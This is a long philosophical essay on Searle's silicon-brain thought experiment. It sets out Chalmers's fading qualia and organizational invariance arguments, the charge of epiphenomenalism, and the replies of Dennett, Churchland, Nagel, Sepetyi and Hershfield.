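A behaviourist could make the same complaint about Searle. If pain is a kind of behaviour, or a disposition to it, then a patient without pain can't have all of a normal person's behaviour and dispositions. Searle would presumably reply that by "behaviour" he means movements and sounds, which anyone can describe without mentioning experience. But Chalmers can reply in a similar way, since he uses "physical structure" to mean the distribution of particles, fields and forces in space and time. Searle agrees that no such description contains consciousness, which is part of what he means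 by calling it irreducible.

The two men disagree more about whether something missing from that description can still be physical than about what follows. In his 1993 review of Searle's book for The New York Review of Books, Thomas Nagel doubted that it could. He agreed with Searle that an unconscious zombie could satisfy the behaviourist, functionalist and computational theories of mind. But he asked what it would mean to call an irreducibly subjective feature physical, since being objective is part of being physical. He concluded that Searle had put "an essentially dualistic claim in language that expresses a strong aversion to dualism".

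Searle's argument about behaviour doesn't depend on how this dispute ends, because a property dualist and a biological naturalist can both say that a patient might act normally without feeling anything. The word "physical" matters more to the question of how consciousness could affect what people do.

### What consciousness does for behaviour

On Searle's account, the experience of red normally causes a person to say "red". Losing the experience should therefore break the causal link between the red object and the word, so it isn't obvious why the patient would still say it.

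In the book, Searle accounts for the continued behaviour by stipulating that the chips do whatever behaviour requires. He gives a fuller answer in *How to study consciousness scientifically* (1998), where he considers the objection that consciousness has no evolutionary function because we can easily imagine unconscious beings that behave just as we do. He replies that this is like saying wings are useless to birds because we can imagine birds flying without them, perhaps with rocket engines. In nature, most birds need wings to fly. He adds that he once devised a zombie thought experiment himself, and that it is "irrelevant to the actual causal role of consciousness in the real world".

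Different causes can have the same effect. A steel prop can replace a wooden one under a roof, even though the wooden one was holding the roof up. Similarly, the patient's experience used to make them say "red", and now the chips do. Searle can therefore consistently say that consciousness controls behaviour and that behaviour could continue without it.

If consciousness vanished while behaviour continued, something else would have to take over its work. How hard that would be depends on how much consciousness does, which Searle discusses in chapter 4 of the book. He first rejects the idea that every inherited trait must help an animal to survive. His dog has an unlearned passion for chasing tennis balls, he says, and evolution did not select dogs for that. But he thinks consciousness does help. It gives an animal information about the world through perception and lets the animal change the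 world through voluntary action. He hypothesises that conscious animals have "much greater flexibility, sensitivity, and creativity" and finer powers of discrimination than unconscious mechanisms would have.

Searle's evidence comes from the neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who described epileptic patients who continued what they were doing during a seizure. One, a serious piano student, would pause slightly in his practice, which his mother recognized as the start of an attack, and then go on playing with considerable dexterity. Another sometimes had an attack while walking home from work. He would keep making his way through the busy streets, and might realize later that he could not remember part of the route. A third would keep driving, but might discover afterwards that he had gone through one or more red lights.

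Searle takes these patients to have been totally unconscious. He argues that not all behaviour could be like theirs, because they were doing routine things for which their brains already had well-established pathways, and they lacked the flexibility and creativity of ordinary conscious behaviour.

The patients give some support to the idea that consciousness and behaviour are independent, because they did complicated things with apparently no awareness. But their cases are very different from the second outcome, in which behaviour stays normal. The driver missed red lights, and nobody talking to the pianist would have thought he was "just fine", as observers think Searle's silicon patient is. If anything, the cases suggest that behaviour deteriorates when consciousness is lost.

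Searle's inference that the driver was unconscious is uncertain, because it relies on reports that mention a gap in memory, and a person can be aware of something at the time without remembering it later. A seizure also disrupts many brain processes, so the driver may have missed the lights because his attention or vision was disturbed rather than because he lacked consciousness. Separating these explanations would require a patient who lost only consciousness, a case Searle has to imagine.

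The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1993), in *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, thought that chapter 4 of Searle's book "flatly" contradicted chapter 3. Searle first insists that a patient whose behaviour is unchanged might have no consciousness, and some forty pages later he says that consciousness is what makes us flexible and creative. Dennett suggests that the patient, whose body is still as flexible and creative as before, should therefore conclude that a silicon consciousness is probably providing those abilities.

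Chapter 3 is about what is conceivable and chapter 4 is about how animals actually work, so they don't flatly contradict each other. In the same way, wings help birds to fly even though a rocket could fly without them. But Dennett is right that the two chapters lead to different expectations about the patient. If flexible behaviour in the known world comes from consciousness, then flexible behaviour in the patient is some evidence of consciousness. Searle can reply that silicon is so unlike a brain that the evidence from animals doesn't apply, but then he needs an independent reason to think that silicon can be flexible without being conscious.

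Dennett also objects to the second outcome. Searle tells the patient to imagine their own experience shrinking, and then concludes that the chips have produced no consciousness. Dennett calls this a non sequitur because, while the patient is dying, it may be that "another consciousness is taking over your body". This other consciousness would call itself by the patient's name, recall the patient's memories and mean what it says. Searle can't dismiss this as incoherent, because he has already allowed that silicon might logically support a mind.

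As a criticism of Searle's logic, this is not quite fair, because he explicitly supposes that no consciousness is left in the system, which rules out a new conscious subject as well as the patient. But Dennett exposes a weakness in Searle's method. A reader who takes the patient's point of view can notice only that the patient's own experience is disappearing. Searle has to specify from outside the story whether someone else's has begun.

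### The piston and the charge that consciousness does nothing

Critics have also doubted whether, on Searle's view, consciousness has any physical effects even in an ordinary living brain. Epiphenomenalism is the view that the brain causes conscious states but these states have no physical effects. Searle illustrates it with two computers that perform the same tasks, one of which also gives off a purple glow that stands for consciousness.

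The worry arises because neurons seem to explain everything the body does. When someone decides to raise an arm, motor neurons fire and release the chemical acetylcholine, which makes the muscles contract. This process seems to produce the movement without any contribution from the conscious decision.

Searle replies by comparing consciousness with the solidity of a piston in a car engine. The metal's molecules explain why the piston is solid, and an account of the engine in terms of molecules alone could be complete. But the solidity still matters, and the molecular account explains why engineers make pistons from steel and not butter. Similarly, he thinks the conscious decision does raise the arm, and the neural account explains how. He admits that consciousness might turn out to have little or no effect, just as DNA might turn out to be irrelevant to inheritance, but he considers this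 very unlikely.

In 1997, Searle attacked Chalmers for holding that consciousness is irrelevant to the explanation of behaviour. He objected that, on this view, people who think they eat because they feel hungry are mistaken, and even someone who says "I am in pain" doesn't say so because of the pain. In their exchange (Chalmers and Searle), Chalmers accepted that one can explain behaviour through the brain without mentioning or implying consciousness, but denied that this makes consciousness causally irrelevant. He added that Searle's belief that consciousness is irreducible commits Searle to the same view of explanation.

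Chalmers didn't spell out the argument, but it is easy to reconstruct from Searle's own claims:

1. The interactions of neurons explain every movement of the body.
2. An objective description of those interactions does not contain or imply any facts about conscious experience.
3. So there is an explanation of every bodily movement that does not contain or imply any facts about conscious experience.

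Searle seems to accept both premises. In chapter 5 he denies that consciousness has any causal powers that the behaviour of neurons can't explain, and he mocks the idea that neurons squirt consciousness out and that it then has "a life of its own". He also argues that an objective description of the brain would leave out what pain feels like. He told Chalmers that the facts of nature, including its laws, do imply that a given brain is conscious, which might raise doubt about whether he fully accepts the second premise. But those laws include the ones that connect brains with consciousness, and an objective description of the neurons alone would still leave consciousness out.

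In the letters, Searle answers that he often drinks because he is thirsty, and that he sometimes says "I am in pain" because he is in pain. He says a philosopher who reaches a result that conflicts with this should re-examine the premises. That is good advice, but the premises here are Searle's own, and he doesn't say which one he would give up.

Searle's best defence is that the conclusion is harmless. We can describe an engine in terms of molecules without using the word "solid", but that doesn't make solidity useless. If consciousness is related to neurons as solidity is to molecules, Searle can accept the whole argument and still say that thirst makes him drink.

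Several critics think the comparison fails at this point. Paul Churchland, a materialist who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 1994, observed that in every scientific example of this kind, the small-scale facts constitute the large-scale property rather than merely causing it. The solidity of ice, for example, consists in the stable bonds between its molecules. To illustrate the mistake, Churchland quoted a microwave cookbook which explained that microwaves agitate the molecules in food, creating friction that then creates heat, when in fact the agitation already is the heat.

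Churchland wants Searle to give up irreducibility and accept that mental states may turn out to be brain states. Nagel shares Searle's belief in irreducibility but rejects his comparison of consciousness to liquidity. He writes that we can see why molecules that roll around on one another make a liquid, but that we should expect nothing comparable for neurons and consciousness. Neither Churchland nor Nagel discusses the silicon brain or epiphenomenalism.

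Dmytro Sepetyi (2019), in a paper arguing that Searle's naturalism is really a hybrid form of dualism, applies the distinction to the causal question. A piston is nothing more than its molecules in a certain arrangement, so whatever the molecules do, the piston does. Searle denies that consciousness is nothing more than neurons in a certain arrangement, so he can't credit consciousness with what the neurons do. Sepetyi compares consciousness to the red hair of an athlete who lifts weights. The athlete's strength doesn't give the hair the power to lift anything. He concludes that Searle is in effect an epiphenomenalist, though Searle doesn't call himself one.

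Searle has a reply of sorts in chapter 5, arguing that irreducibility is a trivial result of how we define words. Scientists reduced heat to the motion of molecules by deciding that the feeling of warmth was not part of heat. We could likewise define pain as a pattern of neural activity, but then we would need another word for the feeling, which was what interested us in the first place. On this account, consciousness is irreducible because of our interests, not because it is a strange extra ingredient in the world.

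That may help against the charge of dualism, but it doesn't show that feelings do anything. When scientists explain heat, they set aside the feeling of warmth, which is itself a conscious state. The molecular motion boils the kettle whether or not anyone feels warm. If pain is like the feeling of warmth, we can still ask what it adds to the neural activity that causes it. The comparison with the piston no longer helps, because a full account of the piston's molecules explains all of its solidity and leaves nothing to set aside. Sepetyi's objection therefore seems to succeed against the comparison as Searle presents it, though it doesn't prove that consciousness has no effects. Searle could still reject the first premise and say that neurons alone don't explain everything the body does, but he shows no sign of wanting to.

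Epiphenomenalism would make the second outcome easier to understand. If experience never caused anyone to say "red", nothing needs to replace it, and the patient's voice can carry on as before. But epiphenomenalism would also mean that pain never causes anyone to say "I'm in pain". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, if pains have no physical effects, then either they don't cause the belief that one is in pain, or that belief has no physical effects either. Searle regarded this as absurd, so he can't use the theory to explain how the patient keeps talking.

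If the piston comparison does hold, it raises a different problem for Searle. A car can run without solid pistons if a mechanic replaces the engine with an electric motor. Likewise, the silicon patient might behave normally without consciousness if the chips worked quite differently from neurons. But a ceramic piston that pushed and resisted exactly as the steel one did would also be solid. The more closely the chips reproduce what neurons do to one another, the more Searle's own comparison suggests that consciousness would survive.

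## What the chips copy, and whether a patient could know and be unable to say

The chips could reproduce the right inputs and outputs at very different scales. If each chip replaces a single neuron, every step between the patient's eyes and mouth still happens, though some steps now happen in silicon. If one large chip replaces the whole nervous system, only the inputs from the senses and the outputs to the muscles have to match. Observers would see a normal patient either way, but the scale matters a great deal to the aware stage of the second outcome, in which the patient knows they are losing their sight and hears their own voice deny it.

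### Functional organization in a two-part device

Chalmers specifies a functional organization by giving the number of components, the possible states of each, and a set of rules. The rules fix how each component's next state depends on the inputs and on the previous states of all the components, and how the outputs depend on the components. A physical system has the organization, whatever it is made of, if it divides into the right number of parts and those parts affect one another as the rules require.

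Two systems are functional isomorphs if they share an organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states. Chalmers adds the condition about states because his sleeping twin might share his organization but doesn't share his experiences. Under the principle of organizational invariance, which he proposes as a law of nature, any functional isomorph of a conscious system has experiences just like those of the original.

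A very simple device shows how organization differs from input and output. It has two parts, A and B, and each can be in state 0 or state 1. At every tick of a clock, A takes on the value of the input and B takes on the state that A had just before. The output is whatever state B is in. If both parts start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the device runs like this:

| Tick | Input | State of A | State of B | Output |
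|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The device repeats its input one tick late. Suppose an engineer replaces A with a silicon part that also takes on the value of the input, and leaves B alone. B receives the same values as before, so it still goes through the states 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the engineer then replaces B in the same way, the whole device is silicon and its organization hasn't changed.

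The engineer could instead replace the whole device with a single component that has four states, one for each combination of A's and B's states. Given suitable rules for moving between these states, the component gives the same outputs as the old device for any series of inputs. But no part of it stores the input and passes it on to another part, so its organization is different at the level of A and B.

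A third possibility is to leave A and B in the box, disconnect them, and install a bypass chip that reads the input and drives the output. The outputs are again the same, but A and B no longer have to follow their old rules. At the second tick, B might stay at 0, or respond to the warmth of the chip, while the output reads 1.

Only with the bypass chip can leftover parts of the old device enter states they would not otherwise have entered, and only if they get different inputs or lose their old links to each other. Cutting the wire from B to the output is not enough. If A still receives the input and B still follows A, both will keep in step with the chip, although nothing depends on them any more. Chalmers describes a brain circuit of this kind, which is left "dangling" after a switch transfers its function to a silicon duplicate. Because its inputs are still attached, its states go on changing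 as before.

Chalmers asks for a grain "fine enough" to determine a system's behavioural capacities and dispositions. A description that treats A and B as one component with four states meets that requirement, because it fixes every output the device will ever give. Under that description, the original device and its one-piece replacement have the same organization, so his condition, taken literally, would count the replacement as an isomorph of the original. For brains he usually works at the level of neurons, though he allows that a coarser level might do. His objection to Searle needs neurons, or parts about as small, because it depends on what each remaining part of the brain is doing.

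### Why Chalmers finds no room for the new beliefs

On Chalmers's reading, Searle's trapped patient has true beliefs about their failing experience, but these beliefs have no effect on their behaviour. Chalmers thinks we can rule this out because there is "simply no room in the system" for such beliefs.

Chalmers imagines himself enjoying a basketball game while chips replace his neurons a few at a time. Each chip receives the signals that the old neuron would have received and sends the signals it would have sent. Suppose he believes "I can't see anything" once much of his brain is silicon. Some process in the system must then reflect that belief, even if no behaviour does, unless some very strong form of dualism is true.

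The surviving neurons can't be responsible. They helped support the person's ordinary thoughts about the game, and they still receive their usual signals, so they do what they would have done anyway. They are like B after the engineer has replaced A. If B's being in state 1 at the second tick was once part of a thought about bright uniforms, B is still in state 1 at that tick. Chalmers doesn't think the chips can be responsible either, since Searle is surely not suggesting that silicon has started thinking. The only remaining possibility is some joint effect of neurons and silicon that changes no signal in the brain, which Chalmers calls magical.

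The same goes for the patient's amazement and wish to cry out. Chalmers allows that it is barely plausible that a change of material could turn a few experiences from red to blue. He finds it far less plausible that it could turn the thought "Nice basketball game" into "I seem to be stuck in a bad horror movie!" If someone's thoughts could change that much while their brain worked the same way, thinking would be separate from the brain's workings, like a disembodied mind.

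Beliefs might still depend on the brain in a looser way, through a law by which the same organization produces pleasant thoughts about colours in neurons and thoughts of despair in silicon. Chalmers considers such a law capricious. In his 1997 online reply, he complained that Searle's position required a "particularly bizarre and arbitrary law" of this sort and that Searle had never addressed the argument.

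The law would be even stranger than Chalmers suggests, because the patient's new beliefs are true. People normally learn that their sight is failing because the failure affects the processes that form their beliefs. Here, every remaining part of the brain receives the same signals it would receive if the patient could see perfectly, so the loss of sight cannot produce the belief that sight is lost. The law would still have to produce the right thought at the right moment, and then amazement when the voice gives the wrong answer.

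This objection is only about what the patient thinks and wants. It doesn't rule out the possibility that the patient's visual experience would fade while the patient went on believing that the uniforms looked bright. Chalmers needs his wider fading qualia argument to deal with that.

### What Searle's patient has in their head

In his objection, Chalmers assumes that the chips preserve the brain's fine-grained organization. Searle requires only normal behaviour and the right input-output functions for the nervous system as a whole. He also mentions "the remnants of the system", which suggests that failing tissue remains alongside the chips, as A and B remain in the box with the bypass chip.

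If that is the arrangement, the aware stage is fairly easy to describe in physical terms. The chips alone turn light and sound into speech. The remaining brain tissue still gets signals from the ears, so the patient can hear the doctors, but it gets nothing useful from the eyes. That tissue can then enter whatever states amazement and despair require. Because the chips control the mouth, these states don't affect what the patient says. The patient's beliefs still depend on the brain, specifically the part that the surgeons have bypassed.

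So Chalmers has refuted, or at least made very implausible, the case in which every part keeps its role, but not the case that Searle's words allow. In a footnote, he sets aside Searle's paralysed patient because a silicon system that doesn't duplicate the original organization is irrelevant to the invariance principle. A patient whose chips match only inputs and outputs is irrelevant for the same reason.

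This defence doesn't fit the rest of Searle's story very well. The first chips go into the visual cortex. Suppose those are the only ones so far, and a doctor holds up a red object. If the chips send on the signals that healthy visual tissue would have sent, the living speech areas will receive them and the patient will say "I see a red object". But the tissue involved in the patient's beliefs will receive them as well, so the patient should also believe that they see something red.

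If the patient is losing only sight but no longer controls the voice, either the chips have already taken over much more than vision, or the surgeons have connected the visual chips to the speech areas and to nothing else. In the first case, the chips have to understand the doctor's question, or at least respond as if they did, and choose the words of the answer. Searle mentions neither arrangement. He describes a gradual repair, which sounds like part-by-part replacement, but the trapped patient makes sense only if the chips have bypassed the patient's brain.

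In his review of Chalmers, Searle uses the thought experiment against more than behaviourism, concluding that consciousness "cannot be just a matter of behavior or functional organization". The claim about functional organization requires chips that copy that organization as well as the patient's behaviour. But if the chips do copy it, nothing in the brain could carry the thoughts that the trapped patient is supposed to have and be unable to express.

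Searle may have missed this because he tended to treat organization and behaviour as the same thing, most clearly in his dispute with Chalmers about paralysed patients. In the review, he had argued that people with Guillain-Barré syndrome are conscious although their functional organization is "inappropriate". Chalmers replied that these people function differently from healthy people, so they were no counterexample to a claim about systems that function identically. In the exchange in The New York Review of Books, Searle asked what they were supposed to function differently from. He wrote that their physical behaviour, and therefore their functional organization, is exactly like that of people who are totally unconscious.

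That doesn't follow, even on Searle's own definition. Earlier in the review, he said that a functional organization takes a physical input, processes it through a sequence of causes and effects inside the system, and produces an output. As Chalmers pointed out online, a great deal happens between input and output in a paralysed patient listening to the doctors that doesn't happen in an unconscious patient. The two-part device is another example. A device with a cut output wire gives no output, and neither does one whose parts have stopped working, but A and B are still changing state in the first.

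### Replies open to Searle

Chalmers had argued that if consciousness could vary while organization stayed fixed, a person's experience could change massively without the person ever noticing. Searle objected that "notice" here refers only to the behaviour of noticing and the nonconscious processes that produce it. The patient might consciously notice the change while those processes carried on as usual. Searle said Chalmers could not assume that conscious noticing must match those processes, because that was what he had to prove.

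This is a reasonable complaint about a one-sentence summary of the argument. It is weaker against Chalmers's claim that there is no room for new beliefs, which he had cited by page number in his letter and which Searle didn't discuss. There, Chalmers assumes only that a new belief must involve some difference in how the system works, not that conscious noticing must show up in behaviour.

Searle could reject that assumption too. Silicon differs physically from neurons, so he might say that the patient's new thoughts depend on the change of material, even though every part keeps its role. This view isn't contradictory, which may be enough if he only wants logical possibility. As a view about nature, though, it requires accepting the capricious law. It is also hard to reconcile with the principle that similar causes have similar effects, which Searle relies on in the same chapter to explain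 how people know that dogs are conscious. The surviving neurons are the same cells receiving the same signals as before, so it would be surprising if they had begun to take part in a panic.

Searle might say instead that the chips think the new thoughts, since he has never claimed to rule out thinking silicon *a priori*. But if the chips can despair, the patient has not lost consciousness as the silicon spreads, and the story would no longer lead to a body without a mind. The reply also wouldn't solve the problem, because the chips too are doing just what neurons would have done during a pleasant evening at a basketball game.

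Searle could more cautiously drop the patient's amazement but keep the loss of experience. The patient would go blind without noticing, or would lose the ability to notice at the same rate as their sight. Searle would then have to accept that the patient is badly wrong about their own experience. He would also have to stop asking readers to imagine the loss from the patient's point of view, since the patient might have no loss to report.

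The reply that best fits Searle's words is that the chips bypass the patient's brain. But then we can't learn anything about functionalism from the trapped patient, because a functionalist can agree that the living tissue is conscious precisely because it has the organization of somebody who is frightened and can't speak.

The head may also contain more than one mind. If the chips that run the body have the organization of a healthy brain, then on Chalmers's principle they are conscious, and they see the red object that the voice reports. There would then be a silicon subject who is telling the truth and a human one who can't speak, and Dennett's suspicion that another consciousness might be taking over the body would be correct. Chalmers could accept all this, because he doesn't count a dangling circuit as part of the active system's organization. Searle could avoid it by supposing that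 the chips work quite differently from neurons, but then the case again wouldn't challenge functionalism.

### The connection principle

The philosopher Jeffrey Hershfield has argued that Searle's reading of the silicon brain also conflicts with two doctrines Searle defends later in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, the connection principle and the hypothesis of the Background.

Block, in *Consciousness and accessibility*, sums up the connection principle as the claim that unconscious mental states must be accessible to consciousness in principle. Searle's example is the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which people still hold while they think about other things. He compares it with the fatty coating on nerve fibres. Neither is conscious, and the brain may need both for its mental life, but only the belief is mental.

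Searle argues that what he calls aspectual shape makes the difference. People always think of things in one way and not another. Someone who has never heard of the chemistry can want a glass of water without wanting a glass of H2O. No description of their behaviour settles which they want, because anyone looking for water is also looking for H2O. Searle thinks no description of their neurons, as neurons, settles it either. Yet a person in dreamless sleep still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado, even though their head then contains nothing but neurons at work. How can the belief have an aspectual shape if the neurons don't?

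Searle's solution is that an unconscious belief is a brain state that can cause a conscious thought with that shape. He compares it to a bottle of poison on a shelf, which is poison even when it isn't poisoning anyone. Repression or brain damage may block the conscious thought, but the belief still counts as mental because it is the sort of state that would become conscious if nothing interfered.

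Ned Block objected that this would mean a totally unconscious being could not have beliefs or desires. Searle accepts the consequence. If engineers built an unconscious zombie to look for water, he says, there would be no fact about whether it wanted water or H2O. Programming it to say "I sure do want water" wouldn't help, because there would be no fact about what it meant by "water". The same must be true of the silicon patient once all consciousness has gone. The patient still says "I see a red object" but, on Searle's view, no longer believes that or anything else.

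### The Background and Hershfield's argument

The Background is Searle's name for the abilities and know-how that people need before any thought or sentence can have a definite meaning for them. The word "cut" means the same in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", but someone who ran a lawnmower over the cake would not have done what they were asked. A customer who orders a steak takes it for granted that it won't arrive encased in concrete, and could never list every such mistake in advance, since each addition to the order could itself be misunderstood. Searle thinks a set of capacities prevents these misunderstandings, rather than more beliefs. He tells of a visiting philosopher in Berkeley who doubted this until there was a small earthquake. The visitor then realized that he had relied on the ground staying still without ever *believing* that it does.

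Searle once distinguished the Background capacities from the network of unconscious beliefs that surrounds any particular thought. The connection principle led him to drop this distinction, because if an unconscious belief is only a capacity to produce conscious thoughts, the network is part of the Background too. He now describes memory as "a mechanism for generating current performance", not as the library of stored sentences that people usually picture.

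Hershfield concludes that these doctrines together count against what Searle says about the silicon brain, and that Searle can resist Chalmers's invariance principle only by giving up the thought experiment. One can argue for this from Searle's book. According to the hypothesis of the Background, the trapped patient's thought that they are going blind has a definite meaning only because the patient can do many other things, such as tell seeing from hearing, follow a doctor's question and bring related thoughts to mind. So what the patient is thinking depends partly on what their brain can do.

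Suppose the chips preserve the role of every part. The brain can then process information and produce behaviour exactly as it could before. It can sort red objects from green ones, name their colours and answer follow-up questions about them. These are the abilities of someone who can see, and they don't support the thought "I'm going totally blind". If the chips don't preserve the roles, the patient's abilities may have changed in a way that fits the thought, but then Searle can't use the case to show that functional role is irrelevant.

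The connection principle adds to the difficulty. Suppose a chip has replaced the tissue that held the patient's belief about where the Eiffel Tower is. When someone asks, the chip sends the usual signals to living neurons, which cause the conscious thought that the tower is in Paris. Under the principle, the tissue counted as holding a belief only because it could help cause that thought. The chip can do so too, so it is hard to see why Searle should deny that it holds the belief in the same sense. He admits that his account of the unconscious is dispositional, and finds this ironic because philosophers first proposed such accounts to avoid mentioning consciousness. At least for unconscious states, he seems to agree with functionalists that what a state can cause matters more than what it is made of.

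Searle could answer that the Background consists of capacities of a living brain, which he does describe as neurophysiological, and that silicon doing the same job wouldn't provide them. But if chips can't provide them, the patient loses the Background as the silicon spreads and may soon be unable to understand what is happening. The aware stage would then have to be short, unless the surgeons left the relevant tissue until last.

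Searle could also distinguish what a conscious state is about from whether it exists. The Background fixes the meaning of conscious thoughts, and he says that some of its capacities don't generate consciousness themselves. Functional role might therefore help determine what the patient thinks without determining whether the patient is conscious. The distinction is fair and protects part of Searle's conclusion, but it doesn't defend the case of the trapped patient, because that case requires definite thoughts about blindness, doctors and a voice the patient can't control.

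If the chips bypass the living brain, Hershfield's conclusion is much weaker, and so is Chalmers's objection. The patient's brain tissue still has its old capacities, including speech, and the chips only block them. Searle allows for blocked capacities when he discusses repression and brain damage, so he can allow for them here.

It seems Searle could hold both doctrines without disowning the whole thought experiment. In the final stage there are no conscious thoughts, so no thought's meaning could conflict with what the brain can do. By the connection principle, a system with a person's full organization but no consciousness would also have no beliefs, and Searle is willing to say so. He could offer this system as his counterexample to Chalmers and leave out the trapped patient. But he would then have to explain what the patient's experience is like during the replacement, if the patient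 can never notice losing it.

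## Whether consciousness could fade without the subject noticing

In one of Searle's outcomes, the patient knows what is happening but can't say so. Suppose instead that each chip does the job of the neuron it replaces, and the patient's experience dims without the patient ever thinking that anything is wrong. When a doctor holds up a red object, the patient sincerely reports that it looks bright red. Chalmers's fading qualia argument is about a subject like this ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience). He finds such a subject so implausible that he concludes experience would not fade at all.

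### The argument step by step

Chalmers begins by assuming what he wants to refute, and then looks for a consequence that nobody would want to accept:

1. Suppose that a system called Robot is a functional isomorph of a conscious person but has no experience, because it consists of silicon.
2. A series of systems runs from the person to Robot. At each step a chip takes over from one more neuron and does exactly what that neuron did, so every system in the series is a functional isomorph of the person.
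3. Experience is vivid at one end and absent at the other. So either it vanishes at a single step, or it fades and some systems in the middle have only dim experience.
4. It is very implausible that experience would vanish at a single step.
5. If it fades, some system in the middle is conscious and rational but wrong about everything it experiences.
6. That is very implausible too.
7. So Robot probably has experience after all, and so does any other isomorph of a conscious person.

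Chalmers gives each chip tiny transducers, which convert the electrical and chemical signals reaching a neuron into digital signals and convert the chip's output back. Once chips have replaced two neighbouring neurons, engineers can connect the chips directly. If other brain cells turn out to matter, chips replace those as well. If no chip could do a neuron's job, there could be no silicon isomorph and the argument would not apply to silicon.

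If experience vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron would take the subject from full experience to none. A surgeon could then switch the experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. Chalmers objects that the laws of nature would then contain a sudden jump, unlike any we know of, at an arbitrary point in the series. One could repeat the experiment inside the neuron until the presence of experience depended on a few molecules.

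Chalmers illustrates fading with Joe, who is halfway along the series and watching a basketball game. Joe might see only tepid pink and murky brown where an ordinary spectator sees bright red and yellow uniforms. He hears the crowd as a distant rumble, and his throbbing headache has become a faint twinge. Yet he exclaims about the vivid colours and may complain about the noise. If judgement is a matter of functional role, he also judges that his experience is vivid. He reasons as well as anyone, so confusion would not explain his mistake.

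Chalmers acknowledges that experience often fades in ordinary life, as when people fall asleep. But a drowsy person's functioning changes too, and they don't usually still believe they are wide awake. He also considers people with blindness denial, who can't see but insist that they can. He argues that their capacity to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe's is intact.

Chalmers allows that experience might diminish by degrees, and he objects only to what the cases in between would be like. His argument therefore differs from the old puzzle it may resemble, in which someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time and concludes that a single grain is a heap. That puzzle depends on ignoring the borderline cases between heaps and non-heaps. Chalmers also gives a companion argument, dancing qualia, which he once thought was stronger. In it, flipping a switch between a neural circuit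 and its silicon copy would change a person's experience back and forth without their noticing.

Chalmers also accepts a consequence that Searle would regard as a refutation. Tiny people could replace the neurons one by one, then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of what each neuron would be doing, until one person did all the work, much like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Chalmers thinks the whole system would have experiences, though the man would not share them. A reader who finds this incredible has reason to look for a weak step in his argument.

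### What survives of Searle's 1992 claim

Chalmers denies only that fading qualia are empirically possible. This does not affect Searle's main argument in *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, which requires just a coherent story in which behaviour continues without consciousness.

Even a proof that Joe's situation was self-contradictory would show at most that if one system with a certain organization is conscious, then every system with that organization is. To conclude that the organization guarantees consciousness, one would also need to know that at least one such system is conscious. People know that they themselves are conscious, but this is a fact about the actual world, not a truth of logic. Chalmers therefore claims only that organization guarantees experience as a matter of natural law, a view he calls nonreductive functionalism.

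The argument counts against a stronger claim, that the laws of nature permit a silicon system to work just as a person does without being conscious. Searle didn't clearly make this claim in 1992, when he required his chips to copy only the input-output function of the whole nervous system. By 1997, when he reviewed Chalmers's book, he was arguing that organization and consciousness could be separated, which needed more support than a story without contradictions.

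### The exchange of 1997

In his March 1997 review, Searle treats Chalmers's fading and dancing qualia arguments as essentially one. Searle says Chalmers rules out a mismatch between consciousness and organization by assuming that mental content can't change unless the change is "mirrored in a change in functional organization", and so in the system's behavior. Searle objects that this assumes what Chalmers needs to prove.

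The objection would be right if Chalmers assumed that experience mirrors functional organization. But in his 1995 paper, which makes the same argument, the remarks about mirroring concern beliefs. They come from his answer to Searle's trapped patient, where he denies that a person's thoughts could turn from basketball to despair while the brain worked in the same way. He doesn't assume this about experience, since Joe, the subject of his thought experiment, has experiences that change while his organization stays the same. Chalmers finds it implausible that Joe could be so wrong about his own experience, and Searle doesn't mention Joe.

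Searle's example of an unconscious robot that behaves like a conscious person doesn't support his case either. If the robot is organized differently from a person, it is irrelevant to a principle about isomorphs. If it has the same organization, it is Robot from the first step, and Searle still has to explain what happens to the systems in between. Searle is right that Chalmers hasn't proved such a robot impossible, but Chalmers acknowledges this. He argues only from plausibility, and grants that an opponent can resist the argument by accepting an implausible conclusion.

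Chalmers replied in The New York Review of Books that May. He complained, fairly, that his argument was "not recognizable" in Searle's version. He then restated it in one sentence about massive changes in experience that a person could never notice.

Searle's answer, that the patient might still notice consciously, exposes a real ambiguity but doesn't solve Searle's problem. If Joe consciously notices that the colours have faded, he is in the same position as the trapped patient, with thoughts that no part of his brain could support. If he consciously believes that the colours are still bright, he is as wrong as Chalmers says.

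Searle's own account of belief suggests a third possibility. He thinks a state is a belief only if it is conscious or could become so. He could therefore say that Joe's words about bright red uniforms don't express a belief, and that Joe has faint experiences without any opinion about them. Joe would then not be mistaken, just as a baby can have a headache without being mistaken about it. This is fairly easy to accept near the end of the series, when Joe has little consciousness left. It is much stranger in the middle, where Joe can presumably still think and hear himself praising the colours, yet would have no view about whether what he says is true.

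Searle also claimed that Chalmers gave no argument for a match between experience and functioning and simply assumed his conclusion. This is wrong, because Chalmers relies on the generalization that conscious people who are rational and paying attention can usually judge their own experience correctly. But Searle was close to a real weakness in the argument. All the evidence for the generalization comes from people with brains made of neurons. And if a person's experience did fade while their functioning stayed the same, their reports would sound normal, so nobody could have recorded an exception.

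Chalmers has a good reply to the idea that consciousness could fade unnoticed as silicon replaces neurons. The molecules in a living brain change constantly while the neurons keep their roles. If experience can change unnoticed whenever the material does, people have no good reason to believe their experience has been steady for the last five minutes. Searle could answer that replacing one molecule with another like it is a far smaller change than replacing a neuron with silicon. That is reasonable, but he would need some idea of which physical differences matter to consciousness.

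Searle's other objection was that some paralysed patients are conscious but can't show it. These patients function differently from healthy people, so comparing the two doesn't undermine a principle about systems that function identically.

In his answer, Searle compared the paralysed patient with someone totally unconscious instead of a healthy person. This is a better objection, because two people with the same organization but different experience would refute Chalmers. Searle argued that the two patients behave the same way, and that "functional organization" for Chalmers is always nonconscious. But a description of neurons that leaves out experience is also nonconscious, and it covers much more than behaviour.

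Chalmers counts two systems as isomorphs only if their parts follow the same rules and are in corresponding states. If an injury has made the second patient unconscious, some of the neurons probably no longer respond to one another as they used to, so they follow different rules. If the neurons could still respond normally but are in different states, the patient is like Chalmers's sleeping twin, who is not an isomorph because the states don't correspond. Either way, the two patients are not isomorphs at the level of neurons.

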